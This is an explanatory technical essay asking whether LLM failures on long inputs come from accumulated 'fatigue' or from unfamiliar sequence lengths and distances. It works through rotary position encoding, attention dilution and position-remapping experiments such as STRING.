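# Unfamiliar sequence lengths as an alternative to fatigue in explaining long-context failure

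## Two explanations for failure on long inputs

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next from the text it already has. These models often do worse as that text gets longer, even when the added material is irrelevant to the task. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian et al., 2025) gives an example. A problem sets x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 equal to x2 plus 46, then asks for x3. When the prompt is short, the model answers 146. When 25,000 blank spaces separate the problem from the question, the model copies the conditions correctly and works out that x2 is 100, but three steps later it concludes that x3 cannot be determined because the value of x2 is missing.

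Some researchers describe failures on long inputs as fatigue. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term for degradation that builds up within a single run. A rival explanation is that developers train models mostly on shorter sequences, so long inputs are unfamiliar. More training on long text should fix the problem if the cause is unfamiliarity, whereas fatigue would still recur with every long input.

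The failure occurs in many models and with inputs other than blank space. *Context Rot* (July 2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, covers 18 models. One of its tests uses questions about long chat histories. The full prompts average about 113,000 tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes), and trimmed versions with only the relevant passages average about 300. Every model scored higher on the trimmed prompts. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings (six). Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4, running without extended reasoning, wrongly replied that the history did not contain the dates. In the models that offer extended reasoning, using it raised scores on both kinds of prompt, but a gap remained.

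Another Chroma test asked models to copy out one word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single odd word somewhere in the string. All the models got worse as the string grew. At 5,000 words, the small model Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote "Okay, I'm going to take a break", followed by remarks about the beach and fresh air. This is poor evidence of fatigue, because people write such things after tedious work and a system that predicts text can produce the same sentence without any strain. Chroma does not claim to explain what causes any of these declines.

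These scores describe models from mid-2025. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models and found that trouble locating facts in the middle of a long input had largely disappeared in newer ones. The cause of long-input failures still matters because people now give models documents and histories of more than a million tokens.

### What a model carries through a long input

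A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention is the operation that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, set out the arithmetic. From each token's vector the layer computes a query (roughly, what the token needs from the rest), a key (what it offers) and a value (the content it passes on). The score *s*(*t*, *i*) between the current token *t* and a token *i* is the product of *t*'s query and *i*'s key, up to a fixed scaling. The layer then converts scores into shares:

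*a*(*t*, *i*) = exp *s*(*t*, *i*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp *s*(*t*, *j*)

The sum runs over token *t* and every token before it. The result for token *t* is the average of these tokens' values, weighted by these shares.

Attention shares add up to one, so each new token reduces the shares of the others. If one token holds the evidence and scores 10 points above all the rest, which tie, it receives about 99 percent of the attention among 300 tokens but only about 16 percent among 113,000. This drop is called attention dilution, and it can happen without fatigue or unfamiliar lengths. Real attention is far less uniform than in this example, and a model may learn to score evidence more sharply, so the calculation shows a tendency but doesn't predict how much attention a real model will give the evidence.

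Attention also requires information about token positions, which position encoding supplies. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes position encoding as numerical codes that mark order. In most current designs, the position information depends on relative distance, the number of positions between the token that attends and the token it attends to.

To avoid repeating work, the system stores the keys and values of all past tokens and adds a new pair for each token it generates. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text never changes the stored keys and values of earlier text. In the algebra example, adding 25,000 spaces after the problem statement leaves its stored vectors unchanged. But when the model processes the question, it has many more keys to attend to, and the evidence is much farther back.

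The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while an ordinary model is in use, though there are exceptions in research. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that compresses what it reads into its weights, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) introduces a method for writing information from the prompt into a set of temporary weights. Without such a design, any lasting effect of a long input must be in the stored keys and values or in the text itself.

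Laus and colleagues explain that a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel and works one token at a time only when it generates. Filler near the start of a prompt therefore comes before the question in the text, but the model does not necessarily process it earlier. The idea that work accumulates fits a long answer more naturally than a long prompt.

The context window is easy to confuse with the training length. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model is advertised as able to process at once. It limits what the model accepts but, as Türkoğlu notes, does not guarantee that the model will handle inputs of that length reliably. The training length is the length of the longest sequence used in training, and it can be shorter than the context window.

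### Strain and unfamiliarity

Accumulated strain is a lasting effect of earlier processing that lowers the system's capacity for later work. This is a stronger claim than "accuracy falls late in a long input", because it requires that the processing left something behind and that the same system would have managed the same later work without the earlier processing. In a model with fixed weights, the obvious places to look for such an effect are the stored keys and values and any text the model has written. A fatigue-like reading is a broader category that covers any account of long-context failure as a loss of capacity caused by the system's own earlier activity. Whether attention dilution belongs in that category depends on what counts as "activity".

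Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is given in use. Under this explanation, a model fails on long inputs because it never learned, or barely learned, to handle them. Its ability has not declined during use, so a fresh copy given the same input would fail just as badly. But "unfamiliar with long inputs" combines three claims that can be true or false separately.

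A long input may contain tokens farther apart than any in training. If the training length is *L*, no two tokens in training were *L* or more positions apart, so the model had no chance to learn how attention should handle those distances. This explanation applies only to inputs longer than *L*.

Other distances may have occurred too rarely in training. A sequence of *L* tokens contains *L* − 1 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the full distance of *L* − 1, so the model gets the least practice with the longest distances even if every training text fills the training length. This can cause problems well within the training length, and therefore within the context window.

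Finally, the whole sequence may be longer than any in training, whatever the distances between the tokens that matter. In *LM-Infinite*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) treat this as a separate problem from distance. They prove that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, attention spreads out without limit as the number of tokens grows, and eventually becomes more diffuse than it ever was in training. On this view, dilution does harm partly because the model was not trained on attention this diffuse. Capping the distances would not reduce the dilution, because just as many tokens would still compete for attention.

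### Why accuracy curves leave the question open

Both explanations predict that accuracy falls as the input gets longer. With a longer input, the model processes more tokens, the evidence usually lies farther from the question, distances of that size are rarer in the training data, and attention is spread over more keys. Chroma's increase from 300 to 113,000 tokens changes all of these at once, and also requires the model to find the relevant passages among similar ones. Some tests also get harder as they get longer. Chroma gives the example of Graphwalks, in which the model must search a network of linked nodes that grows with the input.

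The shape of the curve is weak evidence at most. A sharp drop at the training length would fit distances never seen in training, or sequences longer than any seen, while a gradual decline would fit rare distances, dilution or strain. But averaging over many questions can turn sharp failures at different lengths into a smooth decline. Some models also have no clear boundary where a drop would be expected. For example, Chroma ran its Qwen models with a form of position rescaling, which adjusts the position signals and extended the models' limit from 32,768 tokens to 131,072.

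Accuracy also depends on the kind of text surrounding the relevant information. When Chroma hid a fact in a collection of essays or papers, all 18 models did better with the surrounding sentences shuffled than in their natural order, even though the amount of text was the same. In their simple forms, neither the fatigue explanation nor the unfamiliar-length explanation predicts this difference, so an accuracy curve measured with one kind of filler may not hold for another.

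### Five manipulations and their predictions

A better test changes one of these quantities and holds the others constant. The table shows what each claim predicts if the cause it proposes is the only one. "Loss" means lower accuracy than on the ordinary short prompt, and "recovery" means higher accuracy than on the ordinary long prompt.

| Manipulation | Accumulated strain | Distances never seen | Distances seen too rarely | Sequences longer than any seen |
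|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise position numbers without adding tokens | No loss | Loss once the jump passes the training length | Loss even inside the training length, as distances get rarer | No loss |
| Add tokens without raising the distance to the evidence | Loss | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Loss once the total passes the training length |
| Remap positions while the text stays the same | No recovery | Recovery | Recovery, if the new distances are common ones | No recovery |
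| Train on long sequences | Some loss remains | Recovery up to the new training length | Recovery, if long distances become common in training | Recovery up to the new training length |
| Restart with a short context | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery | Recovery |

An experimenter can raise position numbers alone by keeping the prompt short but numbering the question as if, say, 100,000 tokens separated it from the evidence. This creates a positional gap, a jump in the numbering with no readable tokens in between. The model does no extra work, so strain could not explain a drop in accuracy. Du and colleagues use a similar method in which they leave the filler in the prompt but mask it, so that attention reaches only the evidence and the question, which remain far apart. A drop in accuracy would point to unfamiliar positions, but ordinary training text has no gaps in its numbering, so the gap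 itself might be the cause rather than the distance.

Adding tokens while keeping the evidence close is easier. In another design that Du and colleagues use, the filler goes first and the evidence sits immediately before the question. If performance falls, distance to the evidence can't be the only cause, but the result wouldn't distinguish between strain, dilution and total length. The distance from the question to the earliest filler also grows. Han and colleagues argue that attention scores can become extreme at distances beyond the training length. If so, distant filler might disturb the answer even when the evidence is close. Keeping the total within the training length avoids this problem. If performance still falls, the main remaining explanations are strain and dilution, though it is also possible that training included very few long sequences.

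Remapping is the manipulation I would expect a defender of strain to find most awkward to explain away, if it worked.

Remapping changes the distances between tokens while keeping the text and the number of tokens the same. Han and colleagues, for instance, cap every distance at the training length, so attention treats anything farther away as if it were at that distance. They also mask most of the middle of the text, which reduces the number of competing tokens, so their full method does not isolate the effect of distance. If remapping alone restored accuracy, the earlier processing could hardly have caused the failure. If accuracy did not recover, the result would be less informative, because squeezing many distances into a small range can blur the order of neighbouring words.

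Both explanations can account for the results of long-context training, meaning further training on long sequences after training on shorter ones. The strict version of the strain explanation predicts that some loss in performance will remain however familiar the input. But an improvement does not rule out strain, because training might also teach a model to tolerate it, much as practice builds a runner's endurance. If some loss remains, unfamiliarity could still be the cause, since the model may have needed more long examples. The results are informative only if researchers know how much long text the model saw and what kind.

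A restart discards the stored keys and values and begins again with a short prompt. Du and colleagues do this by having the model recite the evidence, then putting the recitation before the question in a new, shorter prompt. Recovery after a restart does not establish fatigue, because the restart removes any strain but also makes the input short and familiar again. A more informative test gives a fresh copy of the model the entire long text. With fixed weights, the copy should rebuild the same keys and values, apart from rounding, and fail in the same way. If it did better, the cause would have to be something other than the text in its context.

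## Rotary position encoding and distances never seen in training

The clearest case of unfamiliarity is a distance between tokens that never occurred in training. Its effect depends on how the model encodes position, and most current models with public weights use rotary position embedding (RoPE). *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and listed "flexibility of sequence length" among its advantages. Models trained with RoPE often fail just beyond their training length, even though the formula can be computed for any length.

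### Why attention needs a position signal

If the vectors that enter a layer carry only the identity of each word, the layer can't distinguish "dog bites man." from "man bites dog." at the full stop. The three words before the full stop have the same keys in both sentences and get the same scores, so the weighted average is the same.

Deeper layers can work out some of the order from the vectors they receive. No token can attend to later ones, so a word with two words before it ends up with a different vector from a word with none. A few models partly rely on this effect. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2, which have no position encoding in some of their layers.

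The first transformers added a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. In one version, the model learned a separate vector for each position, so a model trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens had no vector for position 4,097. RoPE has no such hard limit, which makes its failures less obvious.

### How RoPE turns distance into an angle

A layer usually runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries and keys. In many models, a head's query is a vector of 128 numbers. RoPE treats these as 64 pairs, each representing an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. It rotates the keys in the same way. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotation leaves the vector's magnitude unchanged. RoPE doesn't change the values, so position affects how much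 attention a token receives but not the content it passes on.

Suppose a single pair of dimensions turns 5 degrees per token, and that before rotation the query's arrow points at 40 degrees and the key's at 10. With the query at position 12 and the key at position 10, the arrows turn to 100 and 60 degrees, 40 degrees apart. If both tokens move 100 places along, the arrows turn to 600 and 560 degrees, still 40 apart. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so the score is the same in both places, and position affects it only through the relative distance between the tokens.

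Adding up all the pairs gives the score between the current token *t* and an earlier token *i*, again up to a fixed scaling:

*s*(*t*, *i*) = Σ*ₚ* |*qₚ*| |*kₚ*| cos((*t* − *i*)*θₚ* + *φₚ*), with *θₚ* = *b*^(−2*p*/*d*)

Here *p* numbers the pairs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1, where *d* is the size of the head. |*qₚ*| and |*kₚ*| are the lengths of the two arrows, and *φₚ* is the angle between them before rotation. The frequency *θₚ* is the rotation per token, in radians, and *b* is a constant called the base.

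The pairs need different speeds because a single pair would be ambiguous. At 5 degrees per token, an arrow comes full circle after 72 tokens, so distances of 2 and 74 would look identical. Slower pairs distinguish them, as the hour hand of a clock distinguishes 2:10 from 3:10.

### The angles a model has and hasn't met

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings of several well-known models. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) has a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. With 128 numbers per head, its fastest pair turns one radian (57 degrees) per token. Its slowest, pair 63, turns 10,000^(−126/128), or about 0.0001155, radians per token and needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn.

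| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Rotation over 4,096 tokens | Rotation over 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 turns | 5,215 turns |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 turns | 52 turns |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1 turn | 8 turns |
| 53 | 12,900 | 114 degrees | 2.5 turns |
| 63 | 54,400 | 27 degrees | 217 degrees |

Pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one turn in training, so longer distances rotate them to angles already seen, although the combination of all 64 angles is still new. The other 18 pairs never complete a turn in training, so any distance beyond the training length rotates them to angles not seen in training.

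The change can be large. If the query's and key's arrows in pair 63 start out aligned, the cosine stays between 1 and 0.89 at every distance in training, so this pair always adds to the score. At a distance of 32,768 the cosine is −0.80, so the same pair subtracts almost as much as it added in training, a case the weights were never trained to handle.

### What happens past the training length

Researchers usually measure the damage as perplexity, a form of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (2026), Oka, Saito and colleagues trained small models on 512-token sequences of Wikipedia text. More context ordinarily makes prediction easier, but with a base of 10,000, perplexity rose from 19.4 at 512 tokens to 43.6 at 1,512 and 84.5 at 2,512, and had passed 100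 by 3,512. *E^2-LLM* (2024) reports perplexity above 1,000 for models applied directly to much longer windows.

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) found that a RoPE model trained on 512 tokens kept improving for only about 200 tokens past that length and then got worse. One trained on 1,024 tokens kept improving for only about 100 tokens past its training length. An input of 1,000 tokens is therefore too long for the first model but within the second's training length, though both have the same architecture and do the same amount of processing. If strain came only from the number of tokens processed, both should do worse. A defender of the strain explanation would have to say that training on longer text had increased the second model's tolerance.

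Press and colleagues also changed the position method while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Their method, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), subtracts a penalty from each attention score instead of using rotations. The penalty equals the distance times a slope that differs from head to head. Models with ALiBi reached their best perplexity at about twice the training length and still did well at 10,000 tokens. Since the text and the number of tokens were the same, this is good evidence that the position method causes much of the early failure.

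Good perplexity on long inputs is weaker evidence that ALiBi models can use those inputs. In a model with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. At a distance of 10,000, even the smallest slope subtracts 39 from the attention score, so a token that far back has almost no influence unless its original score was very large. The model can predict the next word quite well from nearby text, so ignoring the rest raises perplexity very little. Tang and colleagues note that RoPE has since largely replaced ALiBi.

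Tang and colleagues attribute the harm from new angles to the slow pairs, whose unfamiliar rotations make attention scores "behave erratically". As a function of distance, the score is a sum of 64 waves. Training shapes that sum only over the distances it includes, and weights that give sensible scores there can give very large ones further out. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) compares two mathematical limits on how far scores can stray, and the limit for distances between trained ones is about 600 times tighter than the general limit that applies beyond them. These are worst cases, so they show that scores can go wrong but not how often they do. Even one stray score matters a good deal, because a distant token that scores 10 points too high gets about 22,000 times the attention it should have relative to other tokens.

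The very slowest pairs may not be the main cause of the failure. When Oka and colleagues switched off the rotation in the slowest tenth of Llama 2's pairs, perplexity at 4,096 tokens rose only from 2.54 to 2.58. When they did the same to the slowest quarter, it rose above 100. They also found that the pair with the longest query and key vectors, which can influence the score most, was on average around pair 53 in Llama 2. They suggest that training favours a pair whose cosine varies as much as possible over the training length, which mathematically happens when the pair completes 0.58 of a full turn. If that is right, models tend to rely on pairs that have not finished a turn by the end of the training length. Pairs like 53 probably contribute more to the failure than pair 63, although pair 63 is the clearest worked example.

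Perplexity can rise even when a model meets no unseen distances. In *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, Huo and Li (2026) trained a small model on 768-token sequences. At 16,000 tokens its perplexity reached 62.9, compared with about 7 or 8 for versions that reuse a fixed set of angles. They attribute the rise to angles the model had not seen in training. But the RoPE layers in this model attend only to the previous 256 tokens, and the remaining attention layers have no position encoding. Each token's rotation reaches new values as the text grows, but the attention score depends only on the difference between two rotations, which stays within the trained range. Something else must explain the gap between the versions, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

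### Copying past the training length

Perplexity averages over many easy predictions. Copying a string is a stricter test, since the model has to find one particular earlier token at every step. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) used strings of only two symbols. One obvious way to copy a string is to keep track of the current position and fetch the token at the same place in the original. Another is to take the last few symbols written, find the same run in the original, and copy the symbol that follows it. The second method breaks down when the string repeats itself, which a string of two symbols does constantly.

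Wen and colleagues trained a two-layer RoPE model on strings of up to 100 tokens and examined its attention. Some heads attended to the markers around the boundary between the original and the copy, apparently using them as fixed points for working out position. Others matched local runs of symbols. When the model failed on a string longer than any in training, the marker pattern held until the copy passed the training length, then became patchy and broke down. The local matching continued, but because the string was repetitive, it could not distinguish the right place from similar ones.

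This is one attention map from one small model, but larger models fail at a similar point. The researchers pretrained RoPE models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 2,000-token sequences, then trained them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. At that length the models copied 97 to 99.6 percent of strings perfectly. At 2,000 tokens they copied 11 to 29 percent perfectly, and at 4,000 tokens they copied none.

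A long copy is also a task where strain seems plausible, because the model writes it one token at a time. The study tested an alternative called 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number and a column number, so the token to copy is always in the row above at a fixed offset, however long the string. The 1.4-billion-parameter version copied 92 percent of the 4,000-token strings, while the ordinary RoPE version copied none. Both had to write the same number of tokens, so the amount of writing can't by itself explain why the ordinary version failed. However, 2D-RoPE also makes the task much easier to learn, and its smaller versions copied only 33 and 13 percent of strings at this length with standard amounts of pretraining.

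Models with ALiBi or with no position encoding also failed on longer strings in the small-scale experiments. These models have no rotation angles, so unfamiliar angles can't explain their failure. Evidently a model can learn a procedure that works only at the lengths it was trained on, whatever its position signal.

Unseen distances also can't explain everything in the study's title. In June 2026 Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other leading models on strings of roughly 130 to 4,000 symbols, with extended reasoning off or set low in three of the five. All five got worse as the strings grew, even though the lengths were far below their context windows and presumably far below their training lengths. In a separate test of three models with the length fixed at 1,000, accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive.

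### Familiar angles and lost information

If unfamiliar angles were the only cause of long-context failure, a model trained on every angle should not fail on long inputs. Men and colleagues tested this by changing the base. A smaller base makes the slow pairs rotate faster. With a base of 500 and 128 numbers per head, even the slowest pair completes a full turn in about 2,850 tokens, so training on 4,096 tokens covers every angle for every pair.

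Men and colleagues trained Llama 2 further with this base, on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Perplexity stayed low up to 128,000 tokens, as the theory of unfamiliar angles predicts. But the model could not retrieve a stated fact from a context of only 1,000 tokens, a quarter of its original training length. It predicts well from nearby words but can no longer use distant ones, which they call a superficial long-context ability.

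Their explanation comes from the formula for the score. Suppose an earlier token's key closely matches the current query, so that the arrows in every pair start out nearly aligned. Each pair then adds an amount proportional to the cosine of its rotation. For a random key the contributions cancel on average. Under simplifying assumptions about how queries and keys vary, the matching token's expected advantage at distance *m* is proportional to

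*B*(*m*) = Σ*ₚ* cos(*m* *θₚ*)

At distance zero every cosine is 1, so the sum over 64 pairs is 64. As the distance grows, the angles of the fast pairs spread around the circle and their cosines largely cancel out. Most of the remaining sum comes from slow pairs that have hardly turned. With a small base there are too few of these, and beyond some distance the sum drops below zero. A random token then has a higher expected score than the token the model should attend to.

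This creates a difficulty for model designers because the slowly rotating pairs, which keep distant information findable, are also the ones that reach unfamiliar angles when the input is longer than the training length.

Men and colleagues calculated the smallest base that keeps the sum from going negative at any distance up to a given length. That base is about 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000 and 510 million for a million. When they trained Llama 2 on sequences of 32,000 tokens with various bases, retrieval accuracy fell sharply below roughly the predicted value, while perplexity hardly changed. The limit is approximate. By this calculation, Llama 2's original base of 10,000 is too small even for its 4,096 tokens, and Men and colleagues point out that stacked layers can pass information further than a single layer can reach. The calculation also does not account for Oka and colleagues'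 finding that real queries and keys concentrate in certain pairs.

The limit also casts doubt on a more hopeful result from Oka and colleagues. When they set the base to the training length of 512, perplexity at 2,512 tokens was 24.2, compared with 84.5 for a base of 10,000. But a base that small may have the same side effect as Men and colleagues' base of 500, and perplexity would not show it.

Men and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens in two ways, both of which kept every pair's angles within the range covered in its original training. One method raised the base to 5 million. The other slowed the 20 slowest pairs eightfold and the faster ones by smaller amounts, which left the sum below zero at many distances between 15,000 and 30,000. On a retrieval test at 30,000 tokens, the model with the raised base scored 0.27 and the other scored 0.00. Even the better score is poor, so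 keeping the angles familiar and the sum positive does not guarantee success.

Llama 2 had learned with one set of rotations and then had to adapt to another, which may have affected its results. Men and colleagues therefore trained a model of 2 billion parameters from scratch with a base of 100, on sequences of 4,096 tokens. With that base, every pair completes at least six turns in training, and the model had seen every distance up to 4,095. It could still retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens, so unfamiliar distances can't be the reason. A general loss of capacity from reading a long text can't be the reason either, because the model could still find nearby facts.

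## Distances seen too rarely in training

Models also fail to retrieve distant text within their training length, even though every distance in that range has occurred in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has a training length of 128,000 tokens. When researchers hide several numbers in a long document and ask for them at the end, its 8-billion-parameter version does much worse on numbers more than about 90,000 tokens back. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, attribute such failures to too little training on long distances, which are rare in training text.

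In the same test on 13 open models, most failures involved numbers in the first third of the document, farthest from the question. Dilution alone doesn't explain this, because all the hidden numbers compete with the same tokens for the question's attention. Accumulated strain doesn't explain it either, because the keys and values at the start of a document depend on very little earlier text and so should be the least affected.

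### Counting the distances

A token has a partner exactly *i* positions back only if at least *i* tokens come before it. In a sequence of |*s*| tokens, the first *i* tokens fail this condition and the other |*s*| − *i* meet it. A sequence of *i* tokens or fewer has no such pair. Adding up all the training sequences gives the number of times a model meets distance *i*:

*f*(*i*) = Σ*ₛ* max(|*s*| − *i*, 0)

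In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, distance 1 occurs 2,047 times, distance 1,024 occurs 1,024 times, distance 1,536 occurs 512 times and distance 2,047 occurs once. Distances of 1,536 or more are a quarter of the range but only about 6 percent of the token pairs.

Short documents make the imbalance worse, since a text of 300 tokens contains no distances above 299. An and colleagues counted the distances in SlimPajama, a public training collection of 627 billion tokens, with longer texts cut into pieces of 2,048 tokens. About a fifth of the sequences had between 256 and 512 tokens, and another fifth were close to the full length. Distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 percent of the total. The share would be only 6 percent if every sequence were full length, so most of the imbalance arises because any sequence contains fewer long distances than short ones.

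*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains why rarity could matter. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, and each attention score has only a limited effect on that adjustment. A position that almost never occurs therefore has a negligible total effect on the weights.

But a model may still learn a rare distance well. RoPE uses the same queries and keys at every distance, with no separate weights for distance 2,047, so training at distance 1,500 might carry over. Even distance 2,047, the rarest in full 2,048-token sequences, would occur about 490 million times in a trillion tokens of them. Experiments would have to show whether that is enough.

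### Two models with different training lengths

An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on SlimPajama, one with a training length of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. They trained each model on a trillion tokens and measured its usable length every 10 billion. To do this, they hid four six-digit numbers in a collection of essays, asked for them at the end, and lengthened the text by 128 tokens at a time until the model could no longer find at least two. They ran 500 tests at each length.

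The model with the longer training length improved faster. It reached a usable length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But the two matched when compared by how often the relevant distance had occurred in training. Each reached a usable length of 1,280 tokens when distance 1,280 had occurred about 100 billion times, even though one had by then trained on much more text.

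Given this result, usable length probably doesn't depend only on the total amount of training or on the longest sequence seen. Strain from the number of tokens processed doesn't easily explain the result either, since the same architecture fails on a 1,280-token input early in training and handles it later.

The experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar distances from that of unfamiliar sequence lengths, though. Each token with at least *i* tokens before it has exactly one partner at distance *i*, so *f*(*i*) is also the number of predictions the model made with at least *i* tokens of earlier text. A model that has often been trained on distance 1,280 has been trained just as often to find relevant information among more than 1,280 competing tokens. An and colleagues also varied the count only indirectly, by changing training length and the amount of training. They used only two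 small models and acknowledge that they tested no training length above 4,096 tokens.

### Replacing rare distances with common ones

An and colleagues then changed the distances without changing the text. Their method, STRING, reuses smaller position numbers in place of the largest ones, which are the rarest in training. It needs no further training.

Suppose a sequence has nine tokens, and distances of 6 or more are too rare in training to be reliable. The columns below show the distance from the last token to each of the nine, in text order.

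| Step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distances | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove 6 and above | – | – | – | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shift the rest three places left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Add 1 to the shifted numbers | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After the shift, the sixth token has distance 0, as if it were the last token. The final step adds a small constant so that the closest neighbours keep the smallest distances. With so few tokens, adding 1 brings back one of the removed distances, but in a real model the constant is tiny compared with the range of distances. For Llama 3.1, An and colleagues shift distances by about 42,000 and add back 128. A token 42,000 positions back is then treated as 128 back, and the largest distance falls from about 128,000 to about 86,000.

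They tested the method at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks. Eight involve retrieving hidden items, and the other five involve tracing variables through a chain of assignments, aggregating information from the whole text, or answering questions. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after STRING.

| Model | All 13 tasks | Retrieval | Variable tracing | Aggregation | Question answering |
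|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 → 80.0 | 92.6 → 94.0 | 70.4 → 88.1 | 36.2 → 37.6 | 58.8 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 → 81.7 | 78.9 → 92.7 | 59.2 → 95.6 | 39.8 → 50.0 | 47.6 → 63.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.7 → 84.6 | 48.0 → 91.2 | 79.0 → 98.4 | 70.3 → 83.7 | 47.2 → 52.2 |

The two large models gained 15 and 31 points, while the small one gained only 3, nearly half of it from variable tracing. Aggregation stayed poor in both Llama models, so the position numbers are at most part of the cause of that weakness.

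STRING leaves the text unchanged, so its gains are evidence that strain or dilution is not the whole cause of the loss. They also separate the effect of distance from that of sequence length, which the training experiment could not do. An and colleagues go further and call the gains strong evidence that distances seen too rarely in training limit these models.

### Familiar distances or nearer ones

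That conclusion is less secure, because STRING always makes distant text look nearer. It also changes distances that are not especially rare. In Llama 3.1, it treats evidence 60,000 tokens back as if it were about 18,000 back, although 60,000 is well below the cut-off of 86,000. Men and colleagues' calculation showed that a matching token's expected advantage under RoPE tends to shrink with distance, regardless of which distances the model saw in training. Some of STRING's gain could come from reversing that decline.

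A similar ambiguity affects experiments that change position numbers without adding text. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, notes that its position shifts cannot separate the effect of particular rotation frequencies from the effect of positions seen rarely in training.

Shorter distances are not always better, however. In *LaMPE*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) squeezed the distances in long texts into ranges of different sizes and measured perplexity in Llama 2 and Llama 3. For the shorter inputs, perplexity fell as the range widened, then rose again. For the longer ones, it kept falling. The researchers widened the range only to three quarters of the training length because perplexity rose sharply beyond that. The rise at wide ranges fits the idea that models handle distances poorly when those distances were rare in training. The high perplexity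 at narrow ranges probably reflects blurred word order.

Keeping distances within the range common in training isn't enough either. ReRoPE, an earlier method, caps long distances much as Han and colleagues' method does. When An and colleagues set it up to stay within the more common part of the range, Llama 3.1 8B's RULER score fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The model had often seen every distance it now used, but it could no longer tell which of two distant tokens came first.

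Changing the training while leaving the position numbers alone avoids the problem of nearness. *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026) points out that even in long training windows, many of the tokens a model learns to predict have only a short usable context. Its method keeps the same stream of text but gives more weight to predictions with a long context. Compared with ordinary long-context training, this made the context favour the right answer more strongly when the evidence was 4,000 to 64,000 tokens away, and changed almost nothing at short distances. Practice evidently helps at the distances where it was lacking. But the method increases practice with long contexts as well as with long distances, so the result doesn't show which of the two the model needed.

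### Later replications and challenges

Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, reran STRING on Llama 3.1 8B with InfiniteBench, a collection of long-document tasks, and the average score rose from 54.8 to 60.7. An and colleagues had found a similar gain, from 46.4 to 52.5, on a somewhat different selection of tasks. In both papers, the largest improvement was in looking up one value in a long list of random keys and values, where the score in the rerun rose from 54.8 to 81.4.

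It is less clear whether STRING's particular way of reusing position numbers matters. An and colleagues found that none of four rival methods improved Llama 3.1 8B on RULER, including Self-Extend, which keeps exact distances for nearby tokens and gives small groups of distant tokens a shared position number. But in *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes An, found that Self-Extend raised the same model from 74.0 to 82.2, slightly above STRING's 80.0 in the earlier paper. They ran 100 cases per task where the earlier paper ran 500, and the two papers' starting scores differ by 3 points, as much as STRING's whole gain on this model, so the small model's result is weak evidence. The larger gain on Llama 3.1 70B is better supported, because Lu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts distances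 separately for different RoPE pairs, raised that model from 66.4 to 86.4.

The raw count may not be the right measure, because most pairs of tokens 1,280 positions apart are unrelated, and seeing them teaches a model little about using distant evidence. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) finds that how a model uses its rotation frequencies depends on the distances over which tokens in the training text depend on one another. By that measure, a book whose last chapter relies on its first would provide more useful training than a window filled with unrelated articles, although both add the same amount to *f*(*i*).

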